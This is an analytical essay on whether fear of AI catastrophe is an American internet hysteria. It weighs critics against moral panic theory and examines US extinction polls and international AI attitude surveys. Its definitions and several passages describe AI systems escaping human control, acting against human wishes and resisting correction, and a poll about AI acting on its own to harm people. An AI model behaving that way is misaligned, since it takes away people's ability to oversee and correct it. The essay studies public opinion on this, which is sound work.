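# Is fear of AI catastrophe an American internet hysteria? Public opinion, media coverage and the evidence

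## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some researchers, company executives and members of the public believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Some critics call this fear an American internet hysteria. That description combines four claims: that people outside the United States mostly do not share the fear, that online communities created and spread it, that it is out of proportion to the evidence, and that somebody manufactures it for gain. It is hard to find a writer who makes all four, and different critics make different ones. Some of the claims could be true while others are false. How widely people share a fear does not determine whether it is well founded. A belief that started on an obscure web forum can be right, and a company can make money from a danger that exists.

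Existential risk is the risk that something wipes out humanity, or that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The two overlap, but people might lose control of one system and survive the damage, and someone might use a perfectly obedient system to build a weapon that kills everybody. The worry about control stems from what researchers call the alignment problem. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) describes it as the task of making sure that AI systems keep behaving in ways that benefit people as the systems grow more capable.

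### A short history of the warning

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry its best-known early statement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could pursue almost any goal in ways that people could neither survive nor reverse. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hilliard and her colleagues report that almost 34,000 people signed it. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic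 signed it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the starkest version of the case in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on the speed of AI progress. The same month, according to NDTV, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans. President Trump said that month, according to Axios, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

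### Four claims and their tests

The claim that the fear is American appears in the fewest sources. The National Memo's *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI More Than People In Other Countries?* has the premise in its title. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* calls left-wing hostility to AI Anglo-American rather than European. Both are about unease with AI in general, and a person can resent AI for taking jobs without thinking about extinction. Polls would support the claim if representative samples (groups chosen or weighted to match a population) in many countries answered the same question about extinction or loss of control, and Americans were much more worried than the rest. Similar answers in Europe, Asia and Latin America would count against it.

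Even then, a fear that began in America might also find believers elsewhere. In July 2026 a writer for Semafor who calls himself pro-European described his work on Europe 2031, a project about the continent's possible economic collapse. He reported that his fellow writers think far worse outcomes are possible, including human extinction. AI 2027, a scenario by the American group AI Futures Project, inspired Europe 2031. The case shows how such a fear might spread, but a handful of writers can't show what Europeans think.

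The claim that the internet is to blame can likewise mean either that online communities invented the fear or that posts, platforms and news outlets amplified it, carrying it to more people than it first reached. The writer of Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* complains about amplification, and found it frightening that members of the European Parliament had read the story. The claim would be supported if particular arguments appeared on forums first and in newspapers and polls later, or if an experiment showed that reading such posts lastingly raises people's fear. It would also be supported if heavy users of certain sites worried much more than similar people who stay away, though worried people may seek those sites out. Equal worry among people who are rarely online would count against the claim, as would an older source of the fear.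 Hilliard and her colleagues themselves open with the 2004 film *I, Robot* and decades of similar films, and if those films had already caused the fear, the internet's role was smaller.

The reply depends on the word "hysteria". Hilliard and her colleagues, two of whom work at Holistic AI, write of "mass hysteria around robot-induced doomsday", and their evidence for it is the 2023 open letter. Its 34,000 signatures are a poor measure of how frightened a population is, and signing a letter is a fairly calm act. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a liberal German organisation, argues more carefully that public panic about existential risk often does not match current technological developments and draws attention away from biased algorithms and threats to privacy. It made that judgement with the Paris AI summit of early 2025 in mind, and the judgement needs revisiting as the technology changes.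 Supporting the charge of hysteria requires good grounds for thinking the danger is small, and signs that people act or feel as though it were large. The charge would be weaker if informed people with no stake in the matter rated the danger as high, if systems already showed early forms of the feared behaviour, or if the public believed the danger was large but gave that belief little weight.

UnHerd's *The cynical hysteria around AI* (2023) argues that the fear is manufactured. Its subtitle asks why tech billionaires are pretending to be scared, and it opens with a formula for whipping up alarm, which is to find the entrepreneur behind a new AI product and get him to call it dangerous, if possible in an open letter with distinguished co-signatories. Profit alone wouldn't show that the billionaires are pretending, since a person can gain from a warning and mean it. Private messages in which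 executives mocked the danger they preached would show it, and so, less decisively, would warnings that stopped whenever they threatened the speaker's interests. Evidence against the claim would include people who lose money or position by warning, and people who gave the same warning before there was anything to sell.

### The CSIS essay

James A. Lewis, then head of the technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made several of these charges together in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. The paper starts from the position that talk of AI as an existential threat is "nonsense with no basis in fact", and is mostly about why people believe it anyway.

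Lewis traces the fear first to nuclear weapons. He writes that they were the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe, and that from 1945 onwards they gave films and popular culture a plot in which uncontrolled science dooms humanity. He then points to a loss of faith in democratic societies' ability to manage themselves, citing for the United States the 9/11 attacks, China's admission to the World Trade Organization, the 2008 financial crisis and defeat in Middle Eastern wars. He also blames the internet, which gives rumour a giant audience and has weakened any requirement for expertise. Frightening stories draw bigger audiences than happy ones, he argues, and companies and commentators have learned to use this to win attention, so each warning encourages more. Lewis says the result is bad policy, with needless rules that stifle economies and hurt the poor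 more than elites.

Lewis supports his starting position with a list of alarms that came to nothing. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s writers thought that the planet could not sustain four billion people; it now has eight billion. This list is a fair reason to begin sceptical about the next alarm, but it contains no information about AI, and Lewis never discusses how the systems work or what they might do. He writes of the people who warn about AI, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," but his essay offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that. His account of nuclear weapons also weakens his case, because he accepts there that a new technology did once put whole societies at existential risk.

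Lewis's explanations are more useful than his premise because they lead to predictions. If losing faith in institutions makes people fear AI, fear should be highest where trust is lowest. The National Memo cites a Stanford study in which 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against a global average of 54 percent. That fits his explanation, but one country's result in one survey is weak evidence for a cause. Lewis also says that Europe has had similar troubles for more than a century. By his reasoning, Europeans should be frightened too, so although his essay argues hardest for hysteria, it doesn't support the idea that the hysteria is American.

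### What makes a moral panic

Mass hysteria in the strict sense is something close to an illness, and critics of AI fears rarely mean that. What they describe is nearer to a moral panic, the sociologists' term for public alarm that is out of proportion to the threat and that media and campaigners feed. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of how Britain reacted to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria, which Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out with quotations from their book:

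- Concern: people worry more than they did about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Polls, press coverage and lobbying are the usual gauges.
- Hostility: people come to see that group as an enemy of respectable society. The sociologists' name for such a group is a folk devil.
- Consensus: society, or at least some segment of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is at fault.
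- Disproportion: concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify. Campaigners inflate or invent statistics, and deny that other things do as much harm.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and subsides as quickly, though the same issue may return.

Fear of AI catastrophe fits these criteria unevenly. The warnings have gone on since at least 2014, which is long for a panic, although the bursts of 2023 and 2026 might each count as one. The hostility criterion is also hard to apply, because the feared agent is a machine. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it "difficult to imagine a moral panic in the absence of the folk devil". AI companies could fill that role, but unlike most folk devils, their heads have signed some of the warnings.

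The sociologist Sheldon Ungar thought such misfits were part of a general pattern. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) reports his argument that modern fears about technology and the environment differ from moral panics: they tend to rise from the grassroots, experts contradict one another about them, and institutions pass the blame to one another. Ungar also argued that because these fears concern the future, no one can check them against the facts, so the charge of exaggeration cannot be applied to them. Sean Hier replied that the two kinds of anxiety are merging, as people moralise about risks. Cavanagh applied Ungar's distinction to British press stories about the internet from 1995 to 2000 and found both patterns in the same coverage. The stories featured a folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but also blamed internet providers and governments. Fear of a technology can evidently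 share features with a moral panic without fully matching the model.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three explanations of where panics come from, which bear on the charge that fear of AI is manufactured. A panic may grow from widespread anxiety among ordinary people. An elite may engineer it to distract from its own failures, using an issue it knows is exaggerated. Or interest groups in the middle ranks of power, such as professional bodies and campaigners, may drive it. UnHerd's claim that billionaires are pretending fits the elite explanation, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought the least important of the three. According to Critcher, they found that popular feeling and agitation by interest groups together drove the most effective panics.

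Disproportion is the most important criterion here and the hardest to apply. Goode insists that sociologists can measure it. His example is LSD in the 1960s, which caused far more alarm than alcohol, though alcohol did comparable or greater harm. He also offers clues for spotting a panic in progress, including atrocity stories that turn out false, rare outcomes that reporters present as typical, and words like "plague" and "unprecedented". Some of these clues transfer to AI. For example, anyone can check whether an alarming story about an AI system was true. The clue about language does not transfer well, because whether "extinction" is an exaggeration depends on whether the danger is real. The comparison with alcohol has no equivalent either, because it requires two existing harms. In the American panic over missing children in the 1980s, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared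 each year, and journalists could eventually challenge that figure, but there is no such annual figure for human extinction.

When the size of a danger is unknown, people can use the same number to support either side. Hilliard and her colleagues cite forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. AI experts put it at 3 percent, and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 percent. Hilliard and her colleagues conclude that the threat is low. But a 3 percent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38 percent chance amounts to about 30 million, more than four times the seven million that Lewis gives for Covid-19. Not everyone accepts this way of weighing small chances of huge losses, and the forecasts are judgements that could be badly wrong in either direction. Describing the same forecast as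 "only 3 percent" or "240 million expected deaths" is an example of framing, in which the choice of what a report stresses and leaves out suggests how to understand the matter.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, explains why disputes like this tend to persist. People can count muggings, but much of what alarms them is the size of a potential threat, which can't be counted in the same way. Outsiders apply the label "moral panic", and the people concerned would hardly ever accept it, because anyone who uses it already disbelieves them. Cohen himself held that a reaction can be exaggerated even when the problem is real. Garland's best example is Philip Jenkins, a scholar who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins began a book on online child pornography expecting to debunk another one, but after examining the material he tried to raise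 the alarm himself. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there is no comparable material to examine, and both sides have to argue from forecasts, early incidents and how earlier alarms turned out.

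## What Americans tell pollsters about extinction

Between October 2025 and October 2026, pollsters asked Americans at least six times whether AI might wipe out humanity. The share who showed some worry ranged from 27 to 73 percent, and the lowest and highest results came from polls less than four months apart. Opinion may have shifted in that time, but the pollsters also asked very different questions.

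The low figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The high figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It reports that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults and the dates as 24 to 27 September.

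Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent would probably not call it likely, and so would fall outside The Argument's 27 percent. But the same person could reasonably be somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which would put them in Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

The other four results lie in between. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens online, from 31 March to 2 April, how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned, 27 percent somewhat concerned, 22 percent not very concerned and 16 percent not at all concerned, and 18 percent were not sure. An earlier YouGov poll for Yahoo, from 23 to 27 October 2025, asked 1,770 adults how likely they thought it was that AI would one day destroy humanity. Fifty-three percent thought it somewhat or very likely, according to Android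 Central.

Politico and the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, while warnings from Anthropic staff were in the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published the last of the six polls in October. In that poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC's account, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

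### How the cut-off makes the headline

Politico's own summary, which Common Dreams quotes, was that 63 percent of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That figure is the sum of three answers:

17 (almost certain) + 20 (significant) + 26 (moderate) = 63

An editor could accurately report 37 percent by counting only the first two answers, which leaves out people who see a moderate risk, or 17 percent by counting only people who expect the worst. Both figures come from the same 2,064 people.

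The 37 percent is close to the 33 percent who told ABC's pollsters a month later that the risk was high. The choice of cut-off could account for most of the apparent fall from the "63 percent" headline in September to the "33 percent" headline in October, because the September figure includes the 26 percent who answered "moderate".

The near match doesn't prove that the two polls measured the same thing. No one asked the same people both questions, and "significant" and "high" are different words on different scales. ABC's pollsters also asked about extinction alongside other risks. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Extinction may have seemed remote by comparison. Opinion could also have shifted during the month without showing up in the results, because the wording changed too.

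The 37 percent figure isn't necessarily more accurate than the 63 percent one, because "moderate" has no fixed size. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade. Someone who agreed with him might choose "moderate" or "significant", and few people would call a 10 percent chance of everybody dying a minor worry. Politico's 63 percent is a fair count of people who see a substantial risk, but it shouldn't be read as the share who expect to be killed.

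Counting only the "very concerned" also lowers the figures in the other polls, from 45 percent to 18 in YouGov's and from 73 percent to 38 in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's figure is still about twice YouGov's, so something besides the cut-off must account for the difference.

### Other ways that wording moves answers

Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed the survey research for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025). They warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask.

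All six polls used prompted questions, which name the danger for the respondent and can raise the worry that people report. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race before it mentioned any cause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named nuclear weapons as the cause, 66 percent were. The higher second figure is odd, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to worry about humanity ending. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the general event that includes it.

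Naming AI made less difference. When the question named AI, 46 percent were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 41 percent when another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" instead. Some of this concern may therefore reflect a broader unease about technology or the future.

Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This may have affected the Yahoo poll, in which 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 61 percent thought it was likely to keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Those shares add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of respondents must have called both likely. Both statements can be true, because a machine could do terrible damage without being smarter than people. But people don't usually imagine AI destroying humanity that way, and some of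 those respondents were probably just agreeing with each statement. In YouGov's 2023 polling, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. Subtracting that quarter from the AI figure would be wrong, because some people may worry about both, but it does suggest that some respondents will express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names.

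Offering a "not sure" option also affects the results. YouGov offered one in April 2026 and 18 percent chose it, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among YouGov's respondents who did give an opinion, about 54 percent were concerned. Excluding people without an opinion from both polls shrinks the gap between them from 28 points to about 20. The rest might come from Quinnipiac's milder proposition, the later date, or differences in who answered.

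People can think a catastrophe is likely without being concerned about it. In the 2023 poll, 62 percent of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it, perhaps because many believed in a Last Judgement and expected to be saved. For AI the two figures were close, with 44 percent thinking it likely and 46 percent concerned. So whether pollsters ask about likelihood or concern probably explains little of the variation between AI polls, at least if people still answer as they did in 2023.

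YouGov's question about AI also sets no date, so a person who expects an AI disaster in 2030 and one who expects it in 2900 can give the same answer. In 2023, when YouGov asked about extinction from any cause and did set dates, 18 percent of Americans thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51 percent thought so within a thousand years.

Most of the questions also don't specify how AI would kill people. When Quinnipiac asked separately which worried people more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Its 73 percent therefore does not measure how many people fear loss of control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that fear. In its poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though harming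 people falls far short of killing everyone.

### YouGov's test of its own question

In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, YouGov checked whether its own wording had produced a result, which pollsters seldom do. It had just asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Two earlier questions might have made people gloomy. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other, about the proposed pause, quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity".

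After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov asked again from 7 to 11 April, this time with 1,000 adult citizens and several changes:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause to after the questions about extinction.
- It began with the end of humanity in general, asking how likely that was within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years.
- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern, and people who answered "impossible" skipped the second question. Ten percent did.
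- It listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction.

This time 18 percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned. The total was 46 percent in both polls.

That is good evidence that the letter's frightening language did not produce the first result. It is weaker evidence that question order never matters, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, removing the letter's language may have lowered concern while opening with the end of humanity raised it. The test also kept the same "very" and "somewhat concerned" answers, so it can't show how much of the gap between the 2026 polls comes from their different scales. Nor did the 2023 test cover the order YouGov used in April 2026, when it asked about extinction after a list of other possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes and the loss of privacy.

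In the second poll, YouGov also ran a cleaner experiment on a different question, whether respondents supported a six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent when the question cited the signatories' fears, and 60 percent when it added the critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 8 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect of one-sided wording but not a small one.

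AI, at 46 percent, ranked fifth among the nine possible causes of extinction. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66 percent of Americans, a pandemic 53 percent, climate change 52 percent and asteroids 37 percent. On this evidence, Americans in 2023 were about as worried about AI as about several other possible causes, and much less worried about it than about nuclear war.

### Panels, phones and random samples

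YouGov polls an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. It weights their answers so that the sample matches the adult population on age, sex, race, education, past vote and a few other traits, but this corrects only for those traits. If people who join online panels are more interested in technology than others of the same age and education, or more likely to click through a survey without reading it, the weights won't remove the error. In the 2023 poll, one person in ten said they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including aliens and a worldwide inability to have children. Some of them were no doubt sincere, but careless clicking would produce the same pattern.

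A probability sample avoids self-selection by starting from a random draw. Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel for the ABC poll. It recruits that panel by contacting randomly chosen home addresses, and it supplies internet access to households that lack it. Many people still decline, but nobody can sign themselves up. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac conducted its earlier AI poll, in March 2026, by phone. Quinnipiac probably used the phone again in September, because its release records answers that people "volunteer", which usually means that an interviewer was listening.

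These polls give no sign that the worry exists only among people who volunteer for internet surveys. If it did, the figures should fall when pollsters use other samples. ABC's 33 percent is lower than most, but close to Politico's 37 percent, which excludes "moderate" answers. Quinnipiac's figure is the highest of all. However, the questions' wording differs too much for a clean comparison.

The published margins of error are not directly comparable. Politico's margin of plus or minus 2.2 points is what the textbook formula gives for a perfect random sample of 2,064 people. The same formula would give about 3.0 points for YouGov's 2026 sample of 1,099, but YouGov reports 3.8 because it allows for the extra uncertainty from weighting. A similar allowance would push Politico's margin towards 3 points. Neither margin covers errors from question wording or from who joins a panel, and those may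 well be larger.

### Party, age and sex

In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks the figures down further, though its totals differ by a point or two. Seventeen percent of each group chose "almost certain", and similar shares chose "moderate" (29 percent of Harris voters and 27 percent of Trump voters). Most of the gap came from "significant", which 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose.

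ABC's poll found a larger gap, with 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. The cut-off cannot explain the difference, because leaving "moderate" out of the Politico poll gives 43 percent against 34, a 9-point gap that is no larger than before. The difference may arise partly because Politico sorted people by vote and ABC by party. Some Trump voters consider themselves independents, and independents were more worried than Republicans in ABC's poll. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and more Republicans may have adopted his view by October. Chance may also have contributed, since a comparison of two gaps includes the sampling error of four groups.

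Other September polls show how much the gap between the parties depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll with The Economist from 18 to 21 September. CBS asked about AI models that harm people in the same week and found that views did not closely follow party or age. Democrats generally report more fear than Republicans, but a substantial minority of Republicans share it, even in ABC's poll.

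The clearest age difference is from 2023, when 60 percent of adults under 30 and 30 percent of those aged 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. The age gap was about as big for asteroids, alien invasion and acts of God, but there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. Young Americans seem to have been more inclined to worry about most ways the world could end, except the two that older people had grown up with. Their greater worry about AI is therefore weak evidence of a cause specific to AI, such as what they read about it online. Young people also don't dislike AI more in every respect. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 53 percent of people aged 65 and over chose "concerned" to describe their feelings about advances in AI, compared with 39 percent of those under 30.

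Polls on extinction give less detail about men and women. The Express Tribune reports that Politico's pollsters found concern across gender groups. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 27 percent of women and 19 percent of men said advances in AI left them scared, but that question covers every kind of worry about AI, from lost jobs to the end of the world.

Americans who used AI more, or said they knew more about it, reported more fear of extinction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the fear comes from ignorance. In 2023, 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, 36 percent of all respondents in a YouGov survey were concerned, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Respondents described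 their own use and knowledge, and frequent users may also be younger, so these comparisons don't show that knowledge causes fear.

### Has the fear grown?

Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in this research, and Our World in Data says long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. YouGov has come closest to tracking opinion on extinction, repeating a question in almost the same words since 2023. It asked 1,989 adults in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and has published two results from 2025.

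| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 46% | YouGov |
| April 2023, second poll | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

Some of the polls covered adult citizens and others all adults, and the questions that came before this one varied, so a change of 3 or 4 points is too small to show that opinion shifted. The fall to 36 percent and the recovery to 45 percent are probably real. There was no net rise over the three years, although AI systems improved enormously. The starting point may have been unusually high, because the first two polls came soon after the open letter. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026)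 shows a similar plateau for AI in general. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026.

All of YouGov's readings predate September 2026, when AI companies' calls for a slowdown became national news. The Straits Times reports that 69 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed that news. The gap between YouGov's 45 percent in April and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in late September does not establish that fear surged, because the two questions differ so much that Quinnipiac might have found something near 73 percent in April as well.

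Pollsters did repeat a few general questions in the same words over the summer, and the answers changed little. Fifty-five percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53 percent said so in September. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a difference that could be due to chance. People could become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life, so these figures don't rule out a jump in that fear. The simplest way to find out would be to ask YouGov's question again in its April wording.

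## Attitudes to AI in general across countries

None of the large international surveys of attitudes to AI measures fear of extinction or of humans losing control of AI. Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, whether it will help or harm their country, and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. These questions reveal little about fear of catastrophe, partly because a person can like AI and fear it at once. When Gallup, the American polling company, tested draft questions in late 2025, one South African man proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee and also said "This thing is gonna kill us", as Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

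Worry about AI ending humanity and worry about AI in general may even be strongest among different people. In YouGov's 2023 poll, Americans who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI ending humanity than those who never did. But in 2026, Gallup found that Americans who used AI daily were the least worried about it in general. Sixty-eight percent of them were worried, compared with 74 percent of those who had never used it and 80 percent of those in between, according to Cave's New York Times article *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. The international surveys can therefore test only the weaker claim that Americans are unusually uneasy about AI in general.

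### The surveys

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American organisation, has run two international surveys on AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and the results Pew released in September 2026 covered 37. Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, as an early part of a study that will eventually cover 140. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth annual AI Monitor from the French company Ipsos, covered 32 countries.

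| Survey | Fieldwork | People and method |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | January to April 2025 outside the United States | 28,333 adults outside the United States, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in 10 and through an online panel in Australia; separate surveys of 3,605 and 5,023 Americans |
| Pew, 2026 | 8 February to 13 May outside the United States; February and June inside it | 42,151 adults outside the United States, by phone, face to face or online; separate surveys of 5,119 and 3,488 Americans |
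| Gallup, 2026 | 2026, as part of its World Poll | Interviews with at least 1,000 people per country |
| Ipsos, 2026 | 2026 | Mostly online |

Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life. Ipsos asks about AI products and services, for example whether they have more benefits than drawbacks. Gallup gives people a definition of AI before asking how they feel about it. According to Lau and Nugroho, an abstract definition confused people in test interviews, so the final one lists common uses such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country. People who hear that definition probably think of a chatbot when they answer. The scenarios that worry people like Bostrom involve future systems much more capable than today's chatbots.

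### Why Pew and Gallup reached opposite headlines

On 17 September 2026, Pew Research Center reported that people around the world were more often concerned than excited about AI. The medians across countries were 37 percent more concerned than excited and 41 percent equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Five days later, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. Cave reports that positive emotions were more common than negative ones in 34 of them. On average, 72 percent of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41 percent felt worried, sad or angry.

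The two lists of 37 countries differ, but the results also conflict in countries that are on both. Gallup found positive feelings ahead in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that it found the same in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. Pew surveyed all six and found no lead for excitement in any of them. Both pollsters found more optimism in Israel and more pessimism in the United States. For most of the other countries, the conflict must come from differences in what people were asked.

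| | Pew, 2026 | Gallup, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | Does AI make you feel each of several emotions? |
| Answers | More concerned than excited; more excited than concerned; equally concerned and excited | Yes or no to each emotion, including curious, happy, excited, worried, sad and angry |
| Who answered | Everyone in the sample | Only people who had heard of AI |
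| Headline comparison | "More concerned" against "more excited" | Positive emotions against negative ones |

Pew makes people with mixed feelings weigh them against each other or choose the middle answer, which is then left out of the headline. Gallup lets people report both kinds of feeling. Its averages of 72 and 41 percent total 113, so at least 13 percent of respondents must have reported both. Gallup had tested a question closer to Pew's, on whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried", but dropped it because participants resisted the choice. One woman in India, for example, said she was 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried.

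Mixed feelings can't explain the whole disagreement, though. In a typical country in Pew's survey, about 37 percent were mainly concerned, 41 percent had mixed feelings and 14 percent were mainly excited. If everybody with mixed feelings had said yes to both worry and excitement, the totals would be roughly:

concerned: 37 + 41 = 78 percent

excited: 14 + 41 = 55 percent

Concern would still be well ahead. For Gallup's result to be consistent with this, many people who told Pew they were concerned must have avoided Gallup's negative words or accepted one of its positive ones, which is plausible. Gallup counts "curious" as a positive emotion, but a person can be curious about something they dread. "Worried", "sad" and "angry" are also stronger words than "concerned", which might describe a parent with a few doubts about chatbots and homework. Gallup could show how much its result depends on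 "curious" by publishing the figures without it.

Gallup's other questions support its optimistic headline better, because they don't involve curiosity. It asked people who had heard of AI whether it would mostly improve or worsen their daily lives, and whether it would help or harm people in their country. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that majorities in 25 of the 37 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, and majorities in 18 expected it to help people in their country. Both counts are well below 34 out of 37, but they are still hard to reconcile with a world mostly afraid of AI.

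In the United States, changing the wording of the question alters the size of the negative lead but does not reverse it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. In the two surveys that offered a middle option, by Pew and Gallup, only 9 percent gave a positive answer. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent said good and 55 percent said harm. In Britain and Brazil, a change of wording evidently can reverse which view leads.

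### Where the United States stands

Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) took its headline from that year's Pew survey, in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The article notes that Italy had the same percentage. South Korea and India had the lowest, at 16 and 19 percent. In 2026 the American figure was 52 percent, again near the top, in a group that included Australia, Brazil, Canada, Greece, Italy and Poland. Most of these samples are small enough that a difference of 2 or 3 points between two countries means little.

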